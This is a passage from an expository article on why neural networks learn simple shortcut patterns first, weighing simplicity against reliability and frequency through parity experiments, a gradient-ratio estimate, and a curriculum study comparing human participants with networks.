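This matters for methods that depend on the network learning the shortcut first. *Just Train Twice*, for example, trains a network briefly and assumes that the shortcut fails on the examples the network gets wrong. It then trains again with more weight on these examples. Qiu and colleagues measured how well the examples that such methods pick out overlap with those where the shortcut actually fails. Their score is the number of examples in both groups divided by the number in either. The methods worked when a parity of 4 inputs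 was the shortcut for a parity of 10, but on the staircases the score never reached 0.5.

### Simplicity, reliability and frequency

Simple patterns in real data are often also more reliable or more common than complex ones, so reliability or frequency, rather than simplicity, could explain why networks learn them first. Researchers can test each explanation with artificial data.

Networks preferred the less reliable pattern in both the XOR task and Shah and colleagues' experiment with noise, so reliability doesn't fully explain their preference. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately varied a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it). Networks could rely on an easily available feature even when another was more predictive. According to the paper's theory, ReLU networks with one hidden layer have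 this bias, but linear networks don't.

For parities, Qiu and colleagues' analysis allows a rough estimate of how much reliability a simpler pattern can give up. Let the shortcut be a parity of *s* inputs that is right on a share *q* of examples, and the true rule a parity of *c* inputs. With *n* inputs in total, and ignoring constant factors, the shortcut's initial gradient is larger than the rule's by a factor of

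(2*q* − 1) × *n*^((*c* − *s*)/2).

If there are 50 inputs and the shortcut uses two fewer of them than the rule, the ratio of the shortcut's initial gradient to the rule's is 50(2*q* − 1), where *q* is the fraction of examples on which the shortcut is right. The shortcut therefore has the larger initial gradient if it is right on more than 51% of the examples.

A larger initial gradient doesn't determine which pattern the network finally uses. Paren trained networks on two noisy parities. One had 8 inputs and matched the label 85% of the time, while the other varied in length and reliability. With at least 80,000 training examples, fully connected networks and transformers ended up using the more reliable parity in every case. The parities differed in length by at most four inputs, so the experiment didn't test larger differences in complexity.

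In a harder test, five short parities each matched the label 60% of the time, and one longer parity always matched it. With 8,000 examples, the networks usually failed to use the longer parity once it had ten or more inputs, although they could learn one with 16 inputs on its own. The short parities may have interfered with learning the longer one, but they also added as many as 30 inputs irrelevant to it, which could also explain the failure. With new examples at every training step, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often got worse.

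Availability is hard to separate from reliability if we measure it on the network itself. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability this way for shortcuts of varying reliability and found that more reliable ones also scored as more available. Qiu and colleagues and Paren avoided this problem by building the complexity into the data.

*Position* raises the frequency explanation. Choosing between the explanations is hard outside artificial data, as with OpenFold, a network that predicts protein structures. Its early predictions look roughly like its final ones flattened into fewer dimensions, and the paper lists as an open question which account of simplicity bias, if any, would have predicted this.

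In the XOR task, every example contains both the shortcut and the XOR pattern, so neither is more common. The same is true of the linear and slab features. Bell and Sagun argue that differences in complexity between groups can cause gaps in accuracy even when the groups are equally large and there is no obvious shortcut. How often a pattern appears therefore can't explain all the results.

These experiments don't rule out the idea that networks learn first from examples whose gradients point the same way. If a sticker matches the label on 90% of mangoes, its average product with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so most mangoes push its weight in the same direction. For colour, the average is zero because pushes in opposite directions cancel. The sticker is the simpler pattern because it has a linear relationship with the label, and that relationship also aligns the gradients. To separate the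 two explanations, one could build a dataset in which a simple rule determines 10% of the labels and a complex rule determines the other 90%. The network would have to be able to learn the complex rule when trained on that rule alone. Otherwise, the experiment would only test whether the network can learn the complex rule at all.

### Changing the order of the examples

Another way to test the effect of frequency is to change when a network sees simple and complex examples while keeping the total number of each fixed. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*. They showed 207 participants drawings of insects with three features, each with two versions. A rule based on one feature gave the right answer for six of the eight possible insects, and the other two were exceptions. For every participant, they also trained a network with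 32 hidden units on the same 240 examples in the same order.

Overall, exceptions made up a quarter of the examples. One group saw them at a constant rate. For a second group, the share rose from zero to a half over five blocks, and for a third group, it fell. Afterwards, the researchers classified each person and network by the strategy that best matched their answers.

| Order | People: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule and exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule only |
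|---|---|---|---|---|
| More exceptions over time | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Constant mix | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Fewer exceptions over time | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

When the mix was constant, many people used only the simple rule before they learned the exceptions. In the first block, they got 44% of the exceptions right, which is below chance and suggests that they were applying the rule to the exceptions too. Carbonnelle's networks showed similar signs of learning a simple rule first on artificial data.

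The total number of exceptions was the same in all three groups, so it can't explain the differences between them. But the order also changed how reliable the rule was at each stage, and few people started with the simple rule when it wasn't useful. When exceptions were most common at the start, the rule was right on only about half of the examples, and 1.4% of people in that group used it alone in the first block. By the fourth block, as exceptions became rarer, 36.1% did.

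Rubruck and colleagues suggest that learners who adopt a simple rule stop representing the features it doesn't need, and that introducing exceptions gradually helps them represent those features again. In support of this, networks whose initial representations had fewer dimensions benefited more from seeing the rule first. The benefit for exceptions appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise that they tried. They chose the main combination to match people's accuracy, so some of the similarity between people and networks comes from that choice.

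The results could also reflect forgetting. The group that did best on exceptions had seen many of them just before the test, while the group that did worst had seen none in the final block. Ending training with the same mix of examples for all three groups would show how much of the difference remains.
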